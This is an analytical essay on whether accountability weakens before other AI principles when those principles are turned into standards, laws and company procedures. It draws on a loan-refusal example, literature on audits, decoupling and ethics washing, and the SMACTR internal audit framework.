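# Whether accountability is the first AI principle to weaken in practice, and why

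## What accountability requires and how it can be weakened

Accountability is among the principles that governments, companies and expert bodies most often list for building and using artificial intelligence (AI), along with fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. Broadly, it means that whoever makes or uses an AI system has to answer for what the system does. Such a principle is a sentence or two long, and it affects a hospital or a bank only once someone has turned it into checklists, technical standards, legal duties or company procedures, a process called operationalization. Critics say that this process weakens accountability first and most, removing audits, appeals and compensation while other principles hold up better. Evidence about how texts and institutions change over time could disprove that claim.

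### A refused loan

A bank that uses an automated system to decide on personal loans might refuse an applicant because her file lists a payment missed by someone else with the same name.

If the bank's system is auditable, an outsider can check it using records, access and stated criteria. The bank has kept the data, the model version and the rule for refusal, so an outsider can find the stray payment and check whether the same mix-up affected other customers. This gives the applicant evidence but does not get her the loan.

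To have the decision reviewed and changed, she needs an appeal to a reviewer with the power to overrule the system. Computer scientists sometimes offer something similar called recourse, which is a list of changes an applicant could make to get a different result, such as paying off a credit card. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, relay the objection that recourse assumes the original decision was correct. Advice on improving her finances doesn't help this applicant, because her finances weren't the problem.

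Redress means correcting a wrong decision or compensating for the harm it caused. If she has meanwhile borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, winning her appeal won't recover the extra interest, but compensation would. A sanction on the bank, such as a fine, may bring her nothing, but it gives the bank a reason to answer her and to fix the name-matching before it affects another applicant. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that the whole purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct, with punishment and reward as the means.

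A similar case happened in Hamburg. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report by the city's data protection commissioner, describes a financial company whose algorithms rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When the customers asked why, the company did not give them an adequate explanation. The commissioner fined it €492,000, an amount reduced considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its process. The fine was for the inadequate explanation and did not by itself get anyone a card. In a 2018 Finnish case described by Chatham House, a British policy institute, a tribunal ruled on the credit decision itself. It found the refusal discriminatory because the lender had relied on statistics about other people, using criteria such as gender, first language, age and residential area, rather than on the applicant's own record.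 The tribunal prohibited the lender from using the method.

### Actor, forum, consequences

Much of the AI literature starts from a definition of accountability that comes from the study of public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted to establish whether the European Union's institutions answered to anyone, and found that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow definition, in which accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

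In the loan case, the actor is the bank, and the possible forums include the applicant, a court, a regulator and an auditor. Each condition can fail separately. A brochure on the bank's responsible use of AI fails because it is addressed to the general public, and nobody in particular can question it. A letter that gives reasons without inviting a reply comes closer, but still allows no questioning. Kun notices the same gap in writing on AI, which focuses on the request for information and the response and often leaves out the debate between the two sides.

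Writers disagree about the last condition. Some consider reporting, justifying and debating enough, while Kun holds that accountability requires a sanction. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they follow every time. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because he doesn't want to exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are often good at securing redress. His wording is better for judging whether accountability has weakened, because requiring formal penalties would mean ignoring complaint bodies that do get decisions changed.

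Whether an institution is accountable also depends on which forum one has in mind. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows an example from international politics: the World Bank answers closely to the governments that authorize it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and critics can both be right. A lender may be in the same position. Its modelling team has internal accountability to a risk committee, which can demand explanations and dismiss people. External accountability means that the lender answers to a forum outside itself. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, write that being accountable only to oneself is not being accountable at all. That is right for the lender as a whole, however strict its committee, though the team's accountability to the committee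 is still real. Lechterman also rightly defends internal accountability on the grounds that if a system's own operators cannot get an account of what it did, nobody outside will get one either.

Audits divide along the same line, although the labels are unsettled. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which surveyed 152 people working on or around algorithmic audits, calls an audit first-party when an internal team conducts it, second-party when a contractor does, and third-party when the auditor has no contractual relationship with the target. Internal teams have the best access, but their companies rarely publish what they find. Auditors with no contract can publish freely, as ProPublica's journalists did when they showed that a score used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Contracted audits can be presented as more independent than they are.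 Pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates, paid for a study that its own employees co-wrote, then marketed it as a "third-party audit". Researchers protested in an open letter.

Other fields use the words differently. A draft of general auditing guidance from ISO (2025), the international standards body, reserves "second party" for an organisation's audits of its suppliers and other outside parties, and connects "third party" with certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for third-party auditors with deep access to the confidential information of leading AI companies, which in practice requires an agreement with the company. It is more useful to define a third-party audit by independence, as a check against stated criteria by an auditor independent of the organisation audited. A fee from that organisation is a reason to examine the auditor's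 independence more closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they examine. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that policy on algorithms has neglected such outsiders, despite lessons from other fields about involving them.

### Responsibility, transparency and liability

Three neighbouring ideas often stand in for accountability, and a text can contain any of them without giving the applicant a forum.

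Responsibility concerns who did something, or whose job it was to prevent it. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* ties responsibility to everyday praise and blame, and accountability to organized systems that use rules to reward or sanction behaviour. Lechterman cites the view that one can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done without being responsible for it. On that view, the bank must answer for the stray payment even if the mistake began at a credit agency. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) splits accountability into responsibility, auditability and redressability. Responsibility is the easiest of the three to supply on paper, because a bank can satisfy it by naming a manager, without changing anything the applicant would notice.

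Transparency makes information available. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) describes it as passive, in that it invites people to look for themselves, whereas an accountable actor has to come forward and explain. If the bank published its scoring formula, the applicant would still need someone obliged to discuss her file. Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum.

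Liability is legal responsibility backed by legal penalties. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as one of several forms of accountability. That seems right, because a forum can be a court that orders damages or an ombudsman who has no power to order them.

### From principle to procedure

Governments, expert groups and companies write AI principles, and often the same bodies follow up with checklists or toolkits. Australia's government did both at once in 2019. Its discussion paper proposed eight voluntary principles. Under one of them, contestability, anyone affected by an algorithm would have an efficient process for challenging its use or output. As Lyons and colleagues describe it, the accompanying toolkit translated this into "recourse mechanisms", meaning ways to appeal against a harmful automated decision.

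Legislatures write laws. In the European Union, the Commission proposes them and the Parliament and the member states' ministers adopt them. Expert committees at standards organisations write technical standards, which in Europe often come after the law and fill in its detail. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Denmark's national standards body, says that the standards for the EU's AI Act should make it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Finally, the company writes its own policy, and by then the principle may give the applicant a phone number, a form, or nothing.

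A requirement can weaken at any of these steps, and it can do so in five ways.

| Form of weakening | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Leaving a requirement out | The principle promises an appeal, and the bank's procedure contains none. |
| Making it optional or purely internal | The bank "may" review refusals, and only its own staff see the results. |
| Narrowing its scope | The appeal covers only fully automated refusals, so an employee's sign-off removes it. |
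| Delaying it | The duty to keep records starts a year or more after the date first set. |
| Not enforcing it | The duty applies, the bank ignores it, and no regulator acts. |

The European Union's AI Act is a current example of delay. Its main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for some uses. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that these include judging whether a person is creditworthy. The stated reasons were delays in producing standards and appointing national authorities. The sixteen-month delay matters to loan applicants, but it is not evidence that accountability in particular weakened, because the postponed requirements also cover bias, robustness and transparency.

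### What "first" would have to mean

Testing the claim that accountability weakens first requires at least a baseline text that states a requirement, a later text from the same chain of documents, and another principle tracked through the same texts. A chain might run from ethics guidelines to a draft law, a final law, a standard and a bank's policy. The test compares the earliest step at which a requirement of each principle weakens. If the draft law drops the right of appeal, and the duty to test for bias remains until the standard drops it, accountability weakened first in that chain. If the draft law drops both, the principles weakened together and the claim fails for that chain. The claim also fails there if the duty to test for bias is dropped before the right of appeal. One chain is weak evidence, so the result would have to recur in others.

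Weakening can be judged only against a specific baseline. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) interprets Bovens as leaving four things to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. A guideline that specifies none of them can hardly weaken later. The choice of baseline also affects the verdict. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data privacy law, gives people a right to contest certain decisions made solely by automated means, which guidance interprets as a review inside the organisation that made the decision. This right looks thin compared with Australia's broad principle, which belongs to a different chain. Lyons and colleagues report that the GDPR right is stronger than what the EU's 1995 directive offered, so the protection grew within its own chain.

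Failures of accountability are also hard to count separately from failures of other principles. Lechterman takes accountability's main function to be verifying compliance with other principles once people have settled what those require. If so, every unenforced rule on fairness is also a failure of accountability, and accountability would weaken first, or joint first, by definition. The claim that it weakens first can be refuted only if such cases count as ties and only losses of audit, appeal, redress and the duty to answer count against accountability alone. Even then, the comparison can mislead, because a principle with four parts can weaken in more ways than a principle with one. The requirements for each principle should therefore be about equally detailed.

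Searching these documents for the word "accountability" can also mislead readers, because a document may use the word after dropping the mechanisms behind it, or without ever having included them. Chatham House finds that in AI principles the word often refers to impact assessments (structured estimates of possible harm), audits or oversight rather than remedy, which many sets of principles do not provide for.

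Striking cases can be used to argue that accountability works or that it fails. The Hamburg fine and the Finnish ruling are on record because someone complained and a public body acted, but there is no record of applicants who never learned why a bank refused them. A critic can just as easily collect scandals. Neither set of cases shows how often accountability weakens, or whether fairness or privacy fared better in the same places.

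Finally, a duty can move to another document. Someone looking for the applicant's protections only among the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would miss the right to contest in the GDPR and the AI Act's own Article 86, which covers explanations of individual decisions. Before counting a requirement as lost, one has to look for it in related texts and check that the applicant can still use it there.

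There are three competing views on whether and why accountability weakens first. The first is that the organisations accountability would bind help write the rules, and use that influence to remove or soften the checks outsiders could apply to them. The second is that appeals, redress and judgement by a forum are hard to write into a tool or a standard, even when everyone means well, because they depend on institutions and on knowing who did what. The third is that accountability often changes form, moving from ethical promises into audits, legal duties and court cases, and sometimes outlasts the principles listed beside it.

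## The view that accountability is weakened by those it would bind

Critics who hold this view explain the loss of audits, appeals and redress by who bears the burden of them. Accountability, they argue, gives outsiders power over an organisation. The burden falls on a few organisations that know they will bear it, while the benefits are spread thinly over many people who mostly don't know they would benefit. Those few organisations also write or shape the texts that put the principle into practice.

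Accountability differs from other principles because it gives power to outsiders. A bank can promise fairness and then judge for itself whether it has been fair, but if a refused applicant can appeal or an auditor can open the files, somebody else makes that judgement. So a company that wants to act as it likes can still endorse fairness and privacy, as long as nobody outside can check on it or penalise it. This is the view's best reason for expecting accountability to weaken before other principles, since expense alone would be an equally strong reason to resist a strict duty to remove bias.

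Tafani's *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* describes technology giants as replacing law with self-regulation and drawing attention away from injustices that would be "very costly" for them to solve. Employees and customers are badly placed to resist, because they usually face a given kind of dispute once, while a large employer or lender faces it year after year. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites a long line of legal research in which these "repeat players" have the advantage over "one-shotters". Companies also draft their internal policies alone and sit on the committees that write technical standards.

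### What appeals cost a lender

Some invented figures show how lopsided the incentive can be. An imaginary lender refuses 40,000 loan applications a year, and 3% of those applicants, or 1,200 people, appeal. Each review takes $200 of staff time, so reviews cost $240,000. The reviewers uphold 300 appeals, and the lender pays each successful applicant $1,500 in compensation, which adds $450,000. The total is $690,000 a year. One internal test of whether the model treats different groups fairly costs $50,000, about a fourteenth as much, and the lender can keep the result to itself. (The comparison is a little unfair, because a test that finds bias costs far more once the lender acts on it.)

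The same procedure seems to be worth little to any one applicant. A person the lender has refused has a 300 in 40,000 chance of receiving compensation, which makes the right to it worth about $11 on average, plus whatever the loan itself is worth to her. Few people would answer a government consultation for that. The lender could pay several full-time staff to argue against the procedure and still save money.

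The incentive changes if the lender's mistakes were also costing it business. If all 300 successful applicants take out the loan after all and the lender earns $1,000 on each, the net cost of appeals falls to $390,000. Suppose the appeals also expose a fault in how the system matches names, and fixing it wins another 400 good customers a year who would never have appealed. They bring in $400,000, so the procedure now makes $10,000 a year and a purely selfish lender would keep it.

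That lender could raise its gain to $460,000 by keeping the appeals and dropping the compensation. It could also recheck a sample of refusals without giving applicants the right to demand a review. An organization can therefore benefit from finding its errors and still have reason to avoid redress and outside control. If the view is right, compensation should weaken before review does, and internal checks should outlast external ones.

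### Policies that leave the work unchanged

An organisation can keep a requirement on paper and still escape it in practice. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, a founding paper in the sociology of organisations, argued that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them. These bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. But following them closely often interferes with daily work, so organisations keep the formal structure and let the work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

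Inspection threatens such an organisation because it would put the gap between policy and work on record. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected decoupled organisations to minimise inspection and evaluation or turn them into ceremony. They gave the example of hospitals, which try to ignore information on cure rates. For AI, this suggests that a company can tolerate a fairness policy it does not follow, but not an auditor who compares the policy with the model.

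Their theory also limits the prediction. Decoupling is easiest where results are hard to judge, as in schools, and harder for a car maker, whose products customers and governments can inspect one by one. A lender is somewhere in between. It learns which borrowers default but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its own figures omit the mistakes that hurt applicants.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) provides some direct evidence of decoupling, based on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Many had set up review processes, documentation and reusable tools, but the study found "significant decoupling" between these practices and changes to products. The ethics staff had no authority over products and depended on support from senior leaders. They made the most progress when they could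 present a change as preparation for regulation or as quality control, so the prospect of an outside forum gave them leverage they otherwise lacked. But the interviews covered AI ethics work in general, so they cannot show that accountability fared worse than fairness or safety.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and proposes that ethics can lose influence without anyone rejecting it or acting in bad faith. In this account, as competition speeds up, reviews get less time and ethics teams become advisers whose objections don't stop a release. The paper relies on governance documents, public statements and reports, so its account of what happens inside the companies is plausible but not directly observed.

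### When company procedures define the law

Decoupling does more damage when courts fail to recognise it, and Edelman (2016) argued in *Working Law* that this often happened in American employment law. The civil rights statutes forbid discrimination at work without requiring any particular internal procedure. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and equal-opportunity offices. These spread among employers until managers, lawyers and eventually judges took them as a sign of compliance. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity: the organisations that the law regulates partly determine what it means.

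*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It looked for deference, where a judge inferred from the presence of a procedure that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the procedure worked. Deference was most likely when the person suing had little power. In the district courts, it rose from 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999, and in the federal appeal courts from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

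Krieger and colleagues then compared outcomes in 989 of these opinions. For each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny, the employee's odds of winning even part of the case were about two-thirds lower. The drop was almost as large as when a judge examined the procedure and found it adequate. In one harassment case, the employer's policy told the employee to complain first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and gave no protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged the first defect but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do". A court would treat a refused borrower similarly if it accepted an appeals form without asking whether the reviewer could overrule the system.

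The effect was just as strong in a group of rulings where the law barred judges from drawing inferences against the employee. Krieger and colleagues concluded that deference was not mainly a conscious strategy. The study cannot rule out that employers with more procedures also had better cases, and it concerns employment law in the last century. Even so, it is the strongest evidence for the view, because it follows a legal duty over decades and links the change in that duty to who wins in court.

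*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on financial regulation, identifies three conditions that encourage this kind of symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules for companies. A law that required lenders to offer a "meaningful" appeal and left their lawyers to interpret that word would meet all three.

*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), however, replies to Edelman that turning legal duties into management routines is not always harmful. Krieger and colleagues themselves cite research in which compliance agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. The agreements set concrete goals and timetables, and employers had to answer to a federal agency for them.

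### Principles without consequences

Munn (2022) criticizes AI principles more broadly in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calling them meaningless, because their terms are too vague to apply; isolated, because ethics is largely absent from the industry and its training; and "toothless", because breaking them has no consequences. In one example, Google announced an external advisory council in 2019 to review its AI projects against its principles, but the council would have had no power to veto a project. Munn also cites an experiment in which researchers told software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics. The developers' decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group.

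Munn argues that this arrangement gives companies both the reputation that comes with ethical statements and time in which no law restricts them. The proposed remedy is accountability enforced through measures such as lawsuits, fines or bans. Munn's account does not fit easily with the claim that accountability weakens first, because principles that never provided for consequences could not have lost them. The experiment with developers is also weak evidence about corporate interests, since ordinary habit would explain its result just as well.

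Munn's argument belongs to a larger literature on ethics washing. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* describes the charge as one of promoting ethics research and discussion to defuse criticism and regulation "without committing to ethical behavior". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for ethics that serves as a reputational asset but does not bind the company. Published principles alone cannot prove the charge, because the sign of washing is a gap between the policy and regular practice, as *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) points out.

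The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the accusation as a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Times Higher Education quotes him describing an effort to "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of the group's 52 members came from companies or their lobby associations, and four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as scoring citizens. The group deleted the term under pressure from industry members.

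This is good evidence that companies can reshape a text that would bind them, but they removed prohibitions and left accountability in the guidelines. A defender of the view can answer that accountability was harmless to them there because the guidelines were voluntary. Industry was not behind every deletion, however. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics threatened to withdraw unless a passage on long-term risks was removed. If the aim was to prevent regulation altogether, it failed, because the EU later adopted the AI Act. Metzinger, in an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

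*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse the word. The warning applies more to Munn's title than to the case for enforcement.

### Replies to the view

Companies sometimes ask for audits, as the hiring firm Pymetrics did, although that audit was less independent than the firm claimed. A large lender might even want the law to require appeals, because it can spread the cost of an appeals office over more customers than a small competitor can. The organisations bound by the rule would then disagree about it, and anyone defending the view would have to say which of them shaped the rule's text.

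Reputation gives a company less reason to be accountable than it might seem. If Meyer and Rowan are right, the public rewards a company for having the expected procedure, and a published appeals policy earns nearly as much credit as a working one until someone checks. Insurance is more promising. Munn suggests that insurers could put pressure on companies by classing certain practices as risky. An insurer that covers a lender's legal losses has a financial reason to find out whether the appeals procedure works. But applicants who never sue cost the insurer nothing, so it may give them little attention.

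The most serious objection is that a shared interest doesn't prove anyone acted on it. Each company may leave the lobbying to others, or never notice the clause. Supporters can fall back on Frimpong's mechanism or on Edelman's, in which nobody has to intend the result. But this makes the view much harder to refute, because almost any loss of accountability saves some organisation money.

### Telling interest from difficulty

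The rival explanation is that appeals and redress are hard to write into tools and standards, which would produce many of the same losses. Chatham House calls the architecture for third-party AI audits "skeletal". That could be because methods are immature or because companies are reluctant to let auditors in. Chatham House also finds that little ensures an organisation will change its algorithms after an audit, which could have the same two causes.

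Drafting histories could help show whether accountability provisions are weakened because companies oppose them or because they are hard to make workable. Suppose a draft contained a workable appeal, with a deadline and a reviewer who could overrule the system, and the clause disappeared after companies objected to its cost. Difficulty would then be a poor explanation. Company opposition would explain little if drafters tried several wordings that companies were willing to accept and could make none of them work. Successive drafts and consultation responses can provide this evidence, though private lobbying may leave no trace in them.

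It would also help to compare requirements that are easy to write but expensive to meet with ones that are hard to write but cheap to meet. A requirement to pay $1,500 for every wrongful refusal, for example, takes one sentence to write. If payments like that are dropped while vague, inexpensive duties to explain decisions survive, the cause is more likely to be the interests of the organisations bound by them. If the cause were the difficulty of writing the requirements, the payments would survive and the duties to explain would be dropped.

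Finally, universities, charities and professional bodies also write AI principles and toolkits, and most of them will never pay for the appeals they recommend. If their texts leave out appeals as often as company texts do, the writers' self-interest cannot be the main reason for the omission. Anyone making that comparison would have to check who funds these bodies, since Metzinger's examples of ethics washing include an AI ethics institute in Munich financed by Facebook.

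## The view that accountability is hard to write into tools and standards

The rival view explains the lack of appeals and redress without assuming bad faith. Checklists and technical standards work best for things that one organisation can do and measure by itself. A developer working alone can test a loan model for bias, but an appeal needs an applicant who knows that the system refused her and a reviewer who can overrule it, and neither is present when the developer fills in the checklist.

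Computing researchers often avoid this difficulty by treating accountability as a property of software. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, A. Feder Cooper, Helen Nissenbaum and others criticise the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" for shifting responsibility from the people who build, own and run a system to the system itself. Only people and organisations can be answerable to someone, even if the software they use is auditable. If this view is right, logs and tests should survive the move from principles to tools, while appeals and redress drop out even where the people writing the tools have nothing to lose by keeping them.

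### Four barriers

Nissenbaum first described four barriers to accountability in 1996, writing about ordinary software. Cooper and colleagues updated them for machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data.

The "many hands" barrier is the difficulty of finding who is to blame when many people contributed to a harm. Machine learning adds more contributors. One group defines the task and chooses the data, another trains the model and picks the version that scores best, and a third monitors it in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model trained by a large technology company. If a bank's system wrongly refuses a loan, the fault could lie with any of these groups or with the credit agency that supplied the file, and a checklist for one of them covers only its own contribution. Even so, Cooper and colleagues describe tracing such harms as a technical challenge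 that can be addressed.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard that nobody is responsible for. Machine learning makes this excuse more believable, because no model is right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, the developers can say they always expected some errors. A technical standard requiring 94% accuracy would strengthen their excuse, because the system would comply with it.

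People can also blame the computer or the mathematics behind it. When ProPublica found racial bias in the score used to predict reoffending, the score's maker, Northpointe, replied that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and cited one under which it showed no bias. That reply moved the argument away from the company's choice of definition.

An innocent explanation fits the last barrier, ownership without liability, less well. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim liability in their terms of service, and some cite trade secrets when they refuse independent auditors. Cooper and colleagues point out that established companies gain from this arrangement because liability is costly. They trace the four barriers partly to how companies produce software and to the industry's economic and political position, and deny that the barriers are inherent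 in software.

One of their remedies is strict liability, which makes a party pay for a harm without proof that it was at fault. The refused applicant would no longer need to find out whose mistake led to the loan refusal. A legislature can adopt such a rule without solving the problem of many hands, but the author of a checklist cannot, because a checklist cannot make anyone pay.

Fairness was easier to build into tools. Cooper and colleagues observe that researchers could have excused discriminatory results as bugs or as an unavoidable feature of statistics. Many instead developed training methods to counteract biased data. Their work is evidence that determined people can lower the barriers. It is also a reason to expect fairness to outlast accountability in toolkits, since engineers had found a version of fairness they could work on alone.

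### What a doctor answers to

Other professions have faced the same problem, and medicine has gone further than most in solving it. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 initiatives that had published AI principles, many of them close to the classic principles of medical ethics. But medical principles have institutions behind them. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Their profession has long revised its rules after scandals, and it has ethics committees and other methods for applying principles to daily work. Patients harmed by a negligent doctor can sue, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence.

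In Mittelstadt's account, AI development lacked all of this. Companies owe their main duties to shareholders. The two largest professional associations in computing, the IEEE and the ACM, can expel members, but in most countries an expelled member can carry on working because no licence is needed. Both have codes of ethics, but research gives little reason to rely on such codes. One review that Mittelstadt cites found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

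Most of this argument applies to every AI principle, so it doesn't explain why accountability should weaken before the others. A developer with no licence to lose can neglect bias or safety as easily as appeals, and the comparison with medicine therefore explains why AI principles in general have so little effect. The lack of courts and boards is more specific to accountability, because a conscientious developer can test for bias without them but cannot set up a medical board or a malpractice law.

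Mittelstadt finds the charge that industry uses principles to delay regulation "difficult to dismiss", and does not treat the missing institutions as an accident. One proposed remedy is to license the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. Earlier proposals to license computing professionals made little progress.

### Preventing harm in aggregate

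Legislatures could supply the missing forum, but most of their early AI proposals aimed to manage risk instead. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, found laws and bills in the United States and the European Union converging on risk regulation, which tries to measure and reduce a technology's harm across a whole population and accepts some remaining harm in return for the technology's benefits. Its most common tool is the impact assessment. Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* (2023) gives good reasons for choosing risk regulation. AI harms often affect many people at once, their causes are hard to prove in court, and some are only risks of future injury.

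Treating harm as risk makes individual errors easy to accept. The imaginary lender described earlier refused 40,000 applications a year and reversed 300 refusals on appeal. Without an appeals procedure, those 300 people would go without a loan, and a regulator might still consider the error rate, 0.75% of refusals, tolerable. Kaminski writes that risk regulation is typically "not structured to make injured people whole". It also works best on harms that regulators can count, and it loses the information that lawsuits provide about failures nobody predicted.

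Kaminski considers this a policy choice, not something AI forces on lawmakers. The GDPR combines impact assessments with a right to contest some automated decisions, and none of the laws and bills in the study shields companies from lawsuits. But American injury law would not cover many of the harms, so people left to seek remedies in court would often have none.

Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) argue in *Law of Private Remedies in the Governance of AI* that private law relies on individual claimants and financial compensation, and that regulators who copy this model for new technologies will end up with inadequate remedies. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) partly addresses this problem for injuries that show up only in statistics about a group. Suppose a bank refuses creditworthy people from one district more often than similar people elsewhere. No single applicant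 may be able to prove that she would have got the loan in another district, but together the applicants can prove the excess refusals, and a court could assign a remedy to the group. Where such lawsuits are possible, a legislature can consider harm in aggregate and still compensate the people who suffered it.

### Inside a health company

If this view is right, well-meaning developers will struggle with accountability tools. *Situated Accountability* (Henriksen, Enni and Bechmann, 2021) describes a Scandinavian company where this happened. The company had about 30 employees, mostly engineers, and built AI for public healthcare. Henriksen studied it from late 2018 to early 2020 and was there daily from March to August 2019. He helped a team that was developing a predictive system and conducted more than 20 longer interviews with managers and technical staff.

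The developers found the debate about ethical principles remote from their work and suspected that the EU had issued its ethics guidelines to cover up slow progress on legislation. Yet they had built an advanced logging system on their own initiative to trace how they had developed their products. They wanted clear laws early, and guidance on how to act responsibly in healthcare.

Certification appealed to them more because it helped them sell. The company obtained ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard that certifies an organisation's management procedures, not the behaviour of a particular product. It was also preparing for ISO 13485, which it needed to market medical devices in Europe. The director could find no European guidance on applying ISO 13485 to AI and turned to documents from the American drug regulator. The director also complained that certifiers had too few people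 who understood data modelling, and that their audits assumed a fixed specification even though the product's data kept changing. Managers came to treat the preparation as something to finish so that staff could "get back to work".

This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, but here the forum was partly at fault. A company that prepares seriously for an audit and then meets an auditor who doesn't understand its product learns to put less work into the next one.

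The company had planned to show doctors an automatically generated explanation beside each prediction, but this went wrong for technical reasons. The explanations described how the model represented a typical patient. If the model had learned that pulse and blood pressure rise and fall together, it might use only one of them, and the explanation would omit the other, even though both mattered to the doctor. Reading the explanations also took up time that the product was supposed to save. The developers moved towards software that would start a likely medical test automatically, and kept the explanations mainly for finding faults in their own models.

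So a tool meant to help doctors answer to patients became an internal one, after people had seriously tried to make it work. The company also had a commercial interest, since saving doctors' time was part of what it sold. Henriksen and colleagues studied only one company and did not follow fairness or privacy through the same projects, so accountability may have fared no worse there than other principles.

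### An audit before launch

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed the best-developed method for building accountability from inside a company. They argued that outside auditors usually arrive after a system has affected people and often see only its outputs, whereas employees can inspect the training data and recommend abandoning a product before launch. Their framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrated it with an invented consultancy asked to build a tool that screens reports of child abuse for one client and a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles for another.

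In the scoping stage, auditors work out what the product is for and which principles apply. They write an ethical review, with help from independent experts and members of marginalised groups, and an assessment of the product's likely social impact. For the photo booth, the worst likely outcome is that a customer is excluded or annoyed, while an error by the screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

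During mapping, auditors identify who built each part of the system and who can act on the findings, to address the problem of many hands. They interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail so that the team can decide which to test first. They might note that the smile detector could fail people with autism or people from cultures where a straight face is expected in formal photographs.

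In the artifact collection stage, auditors check that the team has produced a datasheet, which describes where the data came from, and a model card, which describes the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. They may require the team to write any missing documents. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

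Auditors then test the system with inputs chosen to make it fail, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity. They might give the screening tool a range of invented family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse.

During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and let customers switch it on themselves, but it might delay or cancel the screening tool. The auditors record these decisions in a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers, and set out their findings in a summary report.

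Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can become a way to manage the organisation's reputation. They describe internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks. Their framework doesn't determine which products deserve an audit, and they leave open how equal a system's error rates must be across groups for the system to be acceptable.

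The framework's treatment of the consultancy's five principles is good evidence that accountability is hard to write into tools and standards. The framework turns safety, fairness and privacy into risks for auditors to analyse and test, and reduces accountability and transparency to collecting documents. Those documents could later help an outside auditor or a court, but none of the five stages gives parents a way to dispute the result when the screening tool wrongly flags them.

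### Rewriting one checklist item

A small example shows the same loss. One principle is that people harmed by a system can challenge a decision and have it corrected. The author of a checklist has to turn this into a question that a developer can answer before launch, when nobody has yet been harmed. The author replaces "challenge" with "give feedback" and drops correction because it can only happen later. The resulting question is "Is there a feedback channel? Yes/No", which a bank could truthfully answer "yes" even if nobody read the feedback.

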